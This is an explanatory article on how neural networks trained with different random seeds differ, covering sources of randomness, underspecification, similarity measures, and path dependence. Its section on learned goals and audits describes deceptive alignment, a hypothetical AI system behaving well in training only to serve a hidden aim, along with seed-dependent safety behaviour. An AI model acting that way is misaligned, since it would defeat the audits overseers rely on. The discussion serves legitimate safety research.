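# Run-to-run variation in trained neural networks as evidence on path dependence

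## What varies between training runs, and why it matters for path dependence

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights usually start random. Gradient descent then compares the network's outputs on a small batch of examples with the desired outputs, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with the next batch. A *run* is one complete training, from starting weights to final weights. Chance affects every run at several points, so two runs of the same code on the same data normally end with different weights.

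Two networks trained on the same data with the same design usually score almost alike on the standard test, but they may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. This matters for what AI safety researchers call path dependence, the extent to which a finished network depends on the course its training happened to take rather than on its data and design. If small accidents of training can change what a network does, they may also change the goals it pursues.

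### Stages of training

A simple image classifier needs only one stage of training, but large language models go through several, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. The first is pretraining, in which developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, and sometimes images or audio. A language model typically learns at this stage by predicting the next word. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't tailored to a particular task.

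Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as medical scans or example answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the network acts without example answers to copy, a scoring rule rewards or penalises the result, and training makes the rewarded kind of action more likely. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train agents that play games or control robots.

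Cost limits the evidence on run-to-run variation. A university group can fine-tune a small model a hundred times, but hardly anyone can afford to pretrain a large one twice just to see what changes.

### Sources of randomness

A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a single number, the *random seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Researchers can therefore change only the seed between training runs and measure how much a property of the final network varies. This variation is called the property's *seed variance*.

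Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of randomness in training. The starting weights are random. The program shuffles the training examples, so their order differs between runs. Many recipes also alter the examples at random, for instance by flipping or cropping images, and many use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step to keep it from relying too heavily on any one part.

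Reinforcement learning adds more sources of variation. The agent picks its actions partly at random, and the environment may be random too, as when a game generates a new level for every attempt. Some algorithms also train on random samples from a replay buffer of past experience, which *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) lists as a source. Chance can also compound in a way it cannot when the data are fixed in advance, because the agent's actions affect what it sees next. A lucky early attempt therefore changes the data the agent learns from afterward.

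The last source of variation is the hardware and software that carry out the arithmetic, which the seed does not control. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of addition can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. Graphics chips split a sum among many parallel workers, and the order in which the partial results are added can vary. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual of a widely used training library, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software releases or hardware platforms. Even on one machine, the library may time several algorithms for the same operation and keep the fastest, which can differ between runs.

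Rounding differences between training runs can change how a model behaves. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions, and measured how often the model admitted failure when it got a puzzle wrong. They kept the seed and data order fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch into pieces, which affects the rounding but not the exact mathematics. Across six such configurations, the model admitted between 19% and 85% of its failures, while the share of puzzles it solved stayed between 33% and 46%. When they repeated one configuration unchanged, all five attempts gave bit-for-bit identical results.

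The randomness can be removed, with some loss of speed. Summers and Dinneen report that forcing one low-level library to behave deterministically reduces speed by about 15%, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a method by Chen and colleagues that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. Exact repetition is useful for debugging but less useful for studying path dependence, because it reproduces one possible outcome and gives no information about the others.

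Different sources of chance, including the starting weights, produced nearly the same variation between runs in an experiment by Summers and Dinneen. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 100 times for each source, varying that source and holding the rest fixed. Accuracy averaged about 90% for every source, with a standard deviation between 0.21 and 0.26 percentage points. Varying all the sources at once gave about the same spread. Any two of the networks disagreed on roughly one test image in ten, whichever source was varied.

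Their explanation is that training amplifies any difference between runs. They changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three passes through the data, the altered network had 41% accuracy and the original had 31%. At the end of training, they had 90.12% and 90.0%. Any source of randomness that changes the weights at all produces at least this much variation, so it hardly matters which source an experimenter varies. This result covers test scores and the overall diversity of predictions in an image classifier and a small language model. It leaves open whether starting weights and data order matter equally for a more specific property, such as which of two rules a network adopts.

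### Underspecification

Suppose a parcel depot wants a network that flags fragile parcels. In its training set of 1,000 parcels, every fragile one happens to have a red label and weigh under two kilograms, while every sturdy one has a white label and weighs more. The rules "red means fragile" and "light means fragile" both fit these data perfectly. Both also score 100% on another 200 held-out parcels from the same depot. This is *in-distribution* testing, which uses inputs from the same source as the training data.

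Then the company installs the network at a second depot, where staff put red labels on anything urgent. Parcels from there are *out-of-distribution*, meaning they differ systematically from the training data. If 100 of the next 400 parcels are red and heavy, and the rest follow the old pattern, the two rules give different answers on a quarter of the parcels. No one could have told from the original test score which rule the network had learned.

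D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this situation its general form. Let $P$ be the source of the training data, and let

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

be the average error of a predictor $f$ on inputs $X$ with correct answers $Y$ from that source, where $\ell$ measures how wrong a single answer is. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different predictors whose $R_P(f)$ is about equally low. An in-distribution test estimates $R_P(f)$ and nothing else, so it cannot separate the members of this set, however many test examples the developers collect. To tell them apart takes a *stress test*, which uses inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues ran such tests on networks that differed only in seed and found wide differences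 in applications from image recognition to medical records.

They distinguish this from an older explanation of why networks fail in use, a structural mismatch between training and deployment. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the doctors' judgement, so the predictor with the best test score had to use them. Every run of that pipeline should show the same defect, whereas with underspecification some runs fail the stress test and others pass.

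Even when two rules fit the data, every run may learn the same one. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes a classifier that could separate two groups of objects by either colour or shape, but training always produces one that uses colour. Machine-learning researchers call a training procedure's tendency to favour one of several solutions that fit the data an *inductive bias*. In the depot example, every seed might produce a label-reader. Seed variance appears when neither the data nor the inductive bias determines which rule the network learns.

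Feng and colleagues show that variation between runs can depend on the training data. They trained their model on examples that sometimes included the phrase "Thanks for the question", with nothing in the prompt to determine when. After reinforcement learning, the frequency of the phrase ranged from 0 to 90% across retrainings. When they instead tied the phrase to an explicit marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

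### Path dependence

In 2022 Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger defined path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training process and training dynamics. They meant it as an umbrella for properties that they suspected, without proof, of going together. There are eight:

1. Variance across runs: how much the final networks differ when only the seed changes.
2. Sensitivity to small changes of setup, such as two laboratories implementing the same recipe slightly differently.
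3. Distinct clusters: whether outcomes fall into a few separate kinds or spread along a continuum.
4. Stability of clusters: whether a run that has entered one kind stays there, even after a small push to its weights.
5. How well the half-trained network predicts the finished one.
6. Sensitivity to early interventions, for instance a few special training examples near the start.
7. Survival of circuits, meaning whether pieces of internal machinery that form early last to the end.
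8. Whether inspecting two candidate solutions is enough to tell which one training will favour, or whether one has to follow the order in which the network learns things.

Retraining the same network with a new seed directly measures only the first of these. Even if nearly every seed led to the same end state, a modest, deliberate intervention early in training might lead to a different one, and the training procedure would then still count as path dependent under the sixth item.

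Hebbar and Hubinger also reduce the list to two simpler questions: how well the middle of a run predicts its end, and how well one run predicts another with slightly different settings. Describing path dependence as "high" or "low" assumes that when one of these predictions is good, the other is poor. With high path dependence, runs diverge and each then keeps the traits it has developed, so the middle of a run is informative about its end but other runs are not. With low path dependence, all runs reach the same solution, possibly after a large late change that wipes out whatever came before. Hubinger's example of low path dependence is grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic performs badly on new problems for a very long time and then learns the exact algorithm.

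The two authors leave open whether the two kinds of predictability really are anti-correlated, and all four combinations are conceivable:

| | Another run predicts this one | Another run does not predict this one |
|---|---|---|
| The middle of a run predicts its end | All runs follow much the same course | Runs part early and keep their character (high path dependence) |
| The middle of a run does not predict its end | A late change brings all runs to one solution (low path dependence) | Runs can still part late in training |

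Hubinger grants in his talk that the top left corner is possible, and the bottom right is possible too. Feng and colleagues resumed training copies of a half-trained model with different randomness, and in the case with the largest spread, the copies differed greatly in how often they admitted failure. Path dependence may also differ between training procedures, in which case no single answer holds for neural networks in general.

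### Learned goals and audits

Agents can have a problem similar to the depot's. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts an earlier definition of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts competently on out-of-distribution inputs but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. Hubinger gives the example of an agent trained to collect a gold coin in a video game where the coin was always at the edge of the screen. Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in training, and the agent learned to go right.

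His larger worry is deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case in which a system behaves well during training only because good behaviour serves some other aim. Such a system would look the same in training as an honest one, so the training score can't determine which one results. That could depend on the inductive bias, chance events in the run, or both.

Path dependence matters for audits, in which a developer or outside examiner tests a trained system for dangerous behaviour. An audit's finding applies to every copy of the system, since the copies share the same weights. But developers also retrain to add new data or repair a fault, and a rival may follow the same recipe from scratch. An audit of one run is good evidence about the next if the recipe determines the system's goal, but if the random seed determines it, the next run needs its own audit. High path dependence would, however, let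 examiners check a system halfway through training, while it was still simpler, and expect the result to hold at the end.

There is evidence that safety-relevant behaviour can change on retraining. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small language models on harmless instruction data with five seeds each and counted how many unsafe requests the resulting models fulfilled. In the most extreme case the score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though random sampling of the models' answers probably contributed to the gap. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that safety-test results for one model carry over poorly to a model from a second pretraining run on the same data.

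Feng and colleagues report the widest spread. Across 20 retrainings of their 1.5-billion-parameter model with different seeds, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, and the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. These results show variation in behaviour, and inferring variation in goals from them requires a further argument. Smaller experiments with models from the Gemma and Phi families did not show the same large spread. Feng and colleagues still conclude that developers who expect a safety-relevant behaviour to survive training should measure it across several retrainings, alongside the usual test of ability.

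## How the similarity of two trained networks is measured

Researchers can compare the networks from two runs by their outputs, their activations (the numbers that pass through a network as it processes an input), or their weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines 53 measures for outputs and activations alone.

Comparing outputs, activations and weights can give different results. If two networks give different outputs for the same input, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the whole difference arises in the last layer. But networks with the same outputs may compute them in different ways, and networks with very different weights may compute exactly the same function. Whether two runs "converged" therefore depends on the measure and on the inputs used to compare them.

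### Outputs

The *accuracy gap* is the difference between two test scores, $|a - a'|$. It costs nothing, since developers compute test scores anyway, but it ignores which inputs each network gets wrong. The *disagreement rate*, also known as churn, compares the answers one input at a time:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \neq \hat y'_i]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y'_i$ are the two networks' answers to input $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The formula doesn't use the correct answers, so it also works on unlabelled inputs.

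Suppose classifiers A and B answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each gets 90% right and says yes half of the time, and they give the same answer to 940 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 870 | 30 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

The two networks are equally accurate but disagree on 6% of inputs. Whether 6% is a lot depends on their accuracy, because two networks can disagree only on inputs that at least one of them gets wrong. These networks are each 90% accurate, so they can disagree on at most 20% of inputs. The image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained were also about 90% accurate, and they disagreed on one image in ten, about half of the maximum.

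*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is $1 - d$. The expected agreement $p_e$ is what two independent classifiers would reach if each kept its own overall proportions of yes and no. In the example, $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, so $\kappa = (0.94 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.88$.

That figure is high partly because two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, remove this effect as well by replacing each answer with "right" or "wrong" and computing kappa on those. They call the result *error consistency*. If A and B made their errors independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of the questions. The actual figure is 94%, so error consistency is $(0.94 - 0.82)/(1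 - 0.82) \approx 0.67$. A score of 0 means that errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that both networks fail on exactly the same inputs.

When there are more than two possible answers, error consistency counts two different mistakes as agreement, such as when one network takes a cat for a dog and the other takes it for a truck. The range of possible scores also depends on the classifiers' accuracies. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy cannot score below −0.11, even if they never fail on the same input, and two classifiers of unequal accuracy cannot reach 1. On a small test, chance alone can change the score. Geirhos and colleagues therefore simulated 100,000 experiments in which two independent decision makers answered 160 questions, and took the spread of the simulated scores as the range that chance can produce. Even a perfect score would not prove that two systems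 work alike. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of quicksort and mergesort, which put any list into the same order by different steps.

With more than two runs, pairwise figures can understate the variation. If each of ten runs differs from the other nine on its own separate 1% of inputs, any two runs disagree on only 2% of inputs, but there is disagreement among the ten on 10% of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues list the 10% figure as *ambiguity*.

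Language models need a finer measure, because they output a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the most likely token is only a small part of that output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the whole distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_s P(s)\,\ln\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

Suppose one model gives three tokens the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another gives them (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Then

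$$0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.2} = 0.1116 - 0.0863 + 0 \approx 0.025 \text{ nats.}$$

A nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits. The second model has a tie for first place, so a disagreement rate would depend on how the software breaks ties, while the KL divergence measures the shift in probability either way. The KL divergence is zero only for identical distributions. It is not symmetric, and swapping the two models changes it to about 0.026. For a symmetric measure, researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint between them.

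To compare whole training runs, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, average the KL divergence over pairs of seeds and over many contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights from two runs and $s$ is the text so far. Earlier studies instead correlated the runs' *surprisals*, the negative logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the token that came next. Fehlauer and colleagues argue that such correlations can understate or overstate the similarity between models. Two untrained models spread their probability almost evenly over all tokens, so their predictions are nearly identical, but their surprisals are almost uncorrelated because the small deviations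 from evenness are random. Two models that predict from word frequencies alone and differ only in temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a distribution, have almost perfectly correlated surprisals although their probabilities differ.

The correlation of surprisals can rank one pair of distributions as more similar than another even when its KL divergence is larger. In the three-token example, halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which turns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into about (0.658, 0.237, 0.105). The KL divergence between the original and the sharpened version is 0.062, yet the correlation of their surprisals is exactly 1, because one set of surprisals is a linear function of the other. For the earlier pair, the divergence is only 0.025 and the correlation is 0.83, counting each token once.

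Expected KL divergence requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, which rules out most comparisons between model families. It is also an average, which can hide large differences on a few kinds of word, so Fehlauer and colleagues compute it separately for frequent and rare tokens and for different parts of speech.

All of these measures depend on the inputs the researcher chooses. In the parcel example from the previous section, a network that learned "red means fragile" and one that learned "light means fragile" have a disagreement rate of zero at the first depot and 25% at the second. Klabunde and colleagues warn that easy inputs can make two networks look alike and out-of-distribution inputs tend to widen the difference.

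### Activations

To compare the internal representations of two networks, researchers feed both the same $n$ inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. For a layer of $p$ neurons, the first network gives a table $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, and the second gives a table $Y$. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so columns in the same position need not correspond, and a useful measure must give the same score when the columns are reordered.

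It is less clear which other changes a measure should ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that it should ignore rotations of the activations and a uniform change of scale. Some older measures, including canonical correlation analysis (CCA), give the same score after any invertible linear transformation, even one that stretches some directions and squeezes others. This seems reasonable because the next layer of a network could undo such a transformation. However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, every measure of this kind gives the same score to all layers whose activations for those inputs are linearly independent, whatever the layers have learned.

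They recommend *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), an existing measure that compares the relations between inputs instead of the neurons. After subtracting each column's mean, one computes $XX^{\mathsf T}$, an $n \times n$ table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is large when the first network gives inputs $i$ and $j$ similar activations. One does the same for $Y$ and then compares the two tables. This works even when the layers have different numbers of neurons, since both tables are $n \times n$. In its usual linear form the score is

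$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two $n \times n$ tables. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes, the score is the cosine of the angle between the tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and for layers with a single neuron it is simply the squared correlation.

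*Procrustes distance* compares the activations directly, after the best possible rotation or reflection has brought them together:

$$\min_{Q}\,\|XQ - Y\|_F$$

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections $Q$. A value of 0 means that the two sets of activations have the same shape and size, and there is no upper limit unless the user first rescales both tables to a standard size. In the comparative tests that Klabunde and colleagues collected, the ranking of Procrustes distance changed strongly with this scaling. They also found that the distance between two random tables grows with the number of neurons, so the same distance can mean a different degree of similarity in a narrow layer than in a wide one.

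*Subspace angles* compare particular directions within a layer. Researchers can train a small linear classifier, or probe, to read some property from the activations, such as a word's part of speech, and the probe's weights mark the directions that carry the property. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions of two probes. The angles $\phi_i$ between them satisfy

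$$\cos\phi_i = \sigma_i(U^{\mathsf T}V)$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes. An angle of 0° means a shared direction and 90° a perpendicular one. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, use these angles to track how a single run changes from one checkpoint to the next. There the neurons keep their identity, so the angles make sense. In two separate runs, neuron 17 of one network has no relation to neuron 17 of the other, and angles between their probes tell us nothing until someone has aligned the two layers. Subspace angles also give a direction that hardly varies the same weight as one that carries most of the activity.

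### Failures of CKA and tests of similarity measures

Kornblith and colleagues first tested CKA and other similarity measures on ten copies of an image network trained from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which under a sensible measure should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and five measures based on CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. On transformers, the network design behind most language models, all the measures passed this test.

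Finding the right layer is a coarse task, however, and CKA can miss small differences that matter because it weights each direction of activity by the square of its variance. Suppose a layer has one main direction with variance 1 and a second with variance 0.1. If we delete the second direction, CKA between the original and the damaged layer is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.995$. If the network used that direction to tell two classes apart, it has lost the distinction with hardly any change in the score. Klabunde and colleagues review experiments on real networks in which researchers deleted directions from the activations, and CKA still indicated high similarity after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent.

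CKA can also change greatly when the activations change in a way that hardly matters. Klabunde and colleagues describe how moving a single input in one of two identical sets of activations can push CKA almost to zero while leaving the classes as easy to separate as before. For example, suppose 100 inputs lie on a line, 50 at −1 and 50 at +1, and one input in an exact copy is shifted at right angles to the line. A shift of 10 units lowers CKA from 1 to 0.71, and a shift of 100 units lowers it to 0.02. The position along the line still separates the two groups perfectly, but the squared distances of one outlier dominate the table. Procrustes distance has the same weakness, since it also adds up squared distances.

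The third problem is a statistical bias in the usual way of computing CKA, which gives too high a score when there are few inputs and many neurons. Two layers of independent random noise, each with $p$ neurons and $n$ inputs, score roughly $p/(n+p)$, which is about 0.5 for 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a correction that makes a score near zero mean no more agreement than chance would produce. Older comparisons without the correction may overstate how much independent runs converge, particularly for wide layers.

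Even a correct CKA score is easy to misread. CKA is a cosine, so a score of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18°, which can make the networks seem less similar. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) reports the angle itself, which runs from 0 for perfectly similar activations to $\pi/2$ for dissimilar ones.

Since nobody knows the true similarity of two layers, researchers test the measures against something observable, usually behaviour. The benchmark in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) covers three kinds of change: deleting important directions, starting from different random weights, and testing on out-of-distribution inputs. A good measure should give larger differences between networks whose accuracy differs more. Procrustes distance did consistently well, while CKA and CCA often did poorly. One suggested reason CKA fails to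 track out-of-distribution errors is that it responds too weakly to moderate differences.

ReSi, a later and larger benchmark, tests more than 20 similarity measures on image, text and graph networks. No measure, including Procrustes distance, did best on all the tests. Some tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in predictions. Others check whether it can tell apart networks trained with different amounts of random labels, altered images or shortcut features, which are cues that happen to predict the answer in training. The shortcut test is the most relevant to claims about path dependence, because a similarity measure would need to detect when networks follow different rules.

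### Weights

The simplest comparison of weights is the *L2 distance*, the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers:

$$\|\theta - \theta'\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (\theta_j - \theta'_j)^2}$$

The L2 distance can be large between two networks that compute the same function, because the order of the hidden neurons is arbitrary. Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

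$$f(x) = 2\,\varphi(3x) + 5\,\varphi(-x)$$

where $\varphi$ is the common ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Swapping the two neurons, each with its incoming and outgoing weights, only swaps the two terms of the sum, so $f$ stays the same. The list of weights changes from (3, −1, 2, 5) to (−1, 3, 5, 2), and the L2 distance between the lists is about 7.1. A layer of ten neurons already has 3,628,800 orderings that all compute the same function. ReLU networks have a further symmetry, since one can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing any output.

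The *loss barrier* asks whether two networks lie in the same low-error region of weight space. One moves in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and looks for the largest rise in error along the way. In the form that Kwok and colleagues use, it is

$$\sup_{\alpha \in (0,1)} \Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big]$$

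where $\ell$ is the average error on the training data and $\alpha$ marks the position on the line. Networks with almost no barrier between them have the property of *linear mode connectivity*.

Reordering can also create a barrier, even though the two networks compute the same function. Halfway between the two versions of the small network above, the weights are (1, 1, 3.5, 3.5) and the function is $7\varphi(x)$. At $x = -1$ it gives 0 where both originals give 5, and at $x = 1$ it gives 7 where they give 6. If the originals are exactly right on these two inputs, the mean squared error at the midpoint is $(25 + 1)/2 = 13$, so the barrier is 13.

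Researchers therefore try to reorder the neurons of one network to match the other before measuring the barrier. Kwok and colleagues use one algorithm that looks for the ordering with the smallest distance between the two networks' weights, and another that matches activations. Neither is certain to find the ordering with the lowest barrier, so the barrier after matching is only an upper bound on that minimum. A low barrier shows that the two runs differed mainly in neuron order. If it remains high, the networks may have learned different functions, or the search may have missed a better ordering.

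Two networks can have zero barrier between them and still behave differently. Suppose a parcel classifier computes the score $a \cdot \text{red} + b \cdot \text{light}$, where each feature is 1 or 0, and flags the parcel as fragile when the score exceeds one half. The weights $(a,b) = (1,0)$ give the rule "red means fragile" and $(0,1)$ give "light means fragile". In the training data, which comes from the first depot, every parcel is either both red and light or neither, so every point on the line between the two sets of weights gives the correct score and the barrier is zero. At the second depot, a quarter of the parcels have only one of the two features, and the classifiers disagree on all of these. Kwok and colleagues also observed differences in activations between networks with no barrier between them. They found that L2 distance and barrier rose together in image classifiers but showed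 little or no correlation in fine-tuned language models, so one measure cannot replace the other.

### Baselines

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what the measure gives for untrained networks. For activations, this baseline is usually above zero, because a network's design tends to make similar pictures produce similar activations even when its weights are random. Kornblith and colleagues found much lower CKA between trained and untrained image networks of the same design than between two trained networks, which is evidence that training produced most of the shared structure. Probes need the same check, since a probe can learn to read labels out of random activations. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore compare each probe on a trained network with a probe on the same network before training.

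The KL divergence between the predictions of two untrained language models is very small because both give nearly equal probability to every token. A low divergence may therefore mean only that neither model has learned much, so reports should give the models' prediction error alongside it.

The opposite baseline compares a network with itself. Language models often sample their answers at random, so the same model can answer the same request differently. If a model refuses a request 70% of the time, two attempts will differ in $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ of cases. A disagreement rate of 45% between two models trained with different seeds would then be very weak evidence of a seed effect. Sampling repeatedly from each model would show how much of the difference between seeds in Fraser and colleagues' safety scores came from sampling alone.

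A more demanding comparison uses an earlier checkpoint of the same run as the baseline. Van der Wal and colleagues compute Cohen's kappa on multiple-choice answers between seeds and between a run's final network and its earlier checkpoints. If two seeds agree about as well as a run's final network agrees with a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training, much of the difference between the seeds may be ordinary late fluctuation. If they agree much less, the runs have converged to different answers.

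## How often independently trained networks disagree in their predictions

Two image classifiers that differ only in random seed usually disagree on about as many test images as each of them gets wrong. If both are 90% accurate, they give different answers to roughly one image in ten. There is a mathematical reason to expect this even when every run has learned the same kind of solution, so it is not clear evidence of path dependence.

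### Equal scores and different answers

Researchers often train the same network several times and average the predictions. Such an *ensemble* tends to work better than any single network. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) looked for the reason by comparing the predictions of separate runs. It used three networks of different sizes, with CIFAR-10 test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and trained each several times from new random weights. Checkpoints from a single run mostly agreed with one another. Final networks from different starting weights disagreed far more, although they were about equally accurate. The paper also joined pairs of networks by a curved path through weight space along which accuracy stayed nearly constant, but the predictions still changed.

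They compared this disagreement with an upper limit, the rate at which two networks would disagree if their mistakes were unrelated. Let the networks have accuracies $a$ and $a'$ on a problem with $C$ classes. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, or when both are wrong in different ways:

$$d = a(1-a') + a'(1-a) + (1-a)(1-a')\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

If two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes made mistakes independently, and their wrong answers were spread evenly over the other classes, they would disagree on $0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 \times 8/9 \approx 19\%$ of inputs. The real runs disagreed less than this, so their mistakes overlap more than independent mistakes would.

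Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured the same thing on a much larger scale. He trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, with 64 passes through the data each time. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the most accurate run beat the least accurate by 1.4 percentage points. With 128 passes, two networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 produced nearly as much disagreement, 5.14%, which agrees with Summers and Dinneen's finding that training amplifies any difference.

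Jordan found that training must be long for one altered weight to cause about as much disagreement as a new seed. In short runs, the altered weight led to disagreement on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, against about 8.5% for a new seed. Training conditions may also explain an apparent conflict between studies. Fort and colleagues found that starting weights cause more disagreement than data order, but Jordan notes that they used a learning rate (which scales each weight change) below the optimum.

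Most of the 1.4-point gap between Jordan's best and worst runs was luck with the particular test images. He split the 10,000 test images into halves and picked the quarter of runs that scored best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. He estimated that true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, has a standard deviation of 0.033 points between seeds. The runs were therefore almost equal in quality but still differed on one answer in twenty. Fine-tuning can be less stable. For the larger version of BERT, an early language model, the estimated standard deviation was 2.08 points.

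In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of identical classifiers on separate sets of examples. The two classifiers agreed with each other about as often as each agreed with the correct answer, so their error rate roughly predicted how often they disagreed. This held approximately for neural networks and for two older kinds of classifier, decision trees and kernel methods. The result is surprising because the error rate alone only implies that disagreement is at most twice as high.

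One might expect much less disagreement between networks that have seen the same examples. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, tested this with 18-layer networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 100 networks for each condition:

| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
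| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training examples only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training examples and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Training the networks on the same data lowered their disagreement only a little. At this accuracy, networks with unrelated mistakes would disagree on at most about 55% of predictions, so even the networks trained on different examples made many of the same mistakes.

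### Why disagreement equals test error

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal, on average over runs, if the ensemble is *calibrated*. For each input $x$, let $q_k(x)$ be the share of all possible runs that answer $k$. The ensemble is calibrated if these shares match how often the answers are correct. For example, A must be the correct answer for 80% of the inputs to which 80% of runs answer A.

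A shorter proof, close to one that Jordan gives, goes as follows. Two independent runs both answer $k$ with probability $q_k^2$, so they agree on the input with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$. Averaged over inputs, the disagreement rate is

$$\text{disagreement} = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \sum_k q_k(x)^2\Big]$$

A single run is right with probability $q_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct answer, so the average error is

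$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - q_y(x)\big]$$

The term $q_y$ is the sum over $k$ of $q_k$ multiplied by 1 if $k$ is the correct answer and by 0 otherwise. Calibration means that among inputs with a given value of $q_k$, the answer $k$ is correct in a fraction $q_k$ of cases. Replacing the 1s and 0s by that average gives

$$\mathbb{E}[q_y] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[q_k \cdot P(y = k \mid q_k)\big] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[q_k^2\big]$$

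and the two rates are equal.

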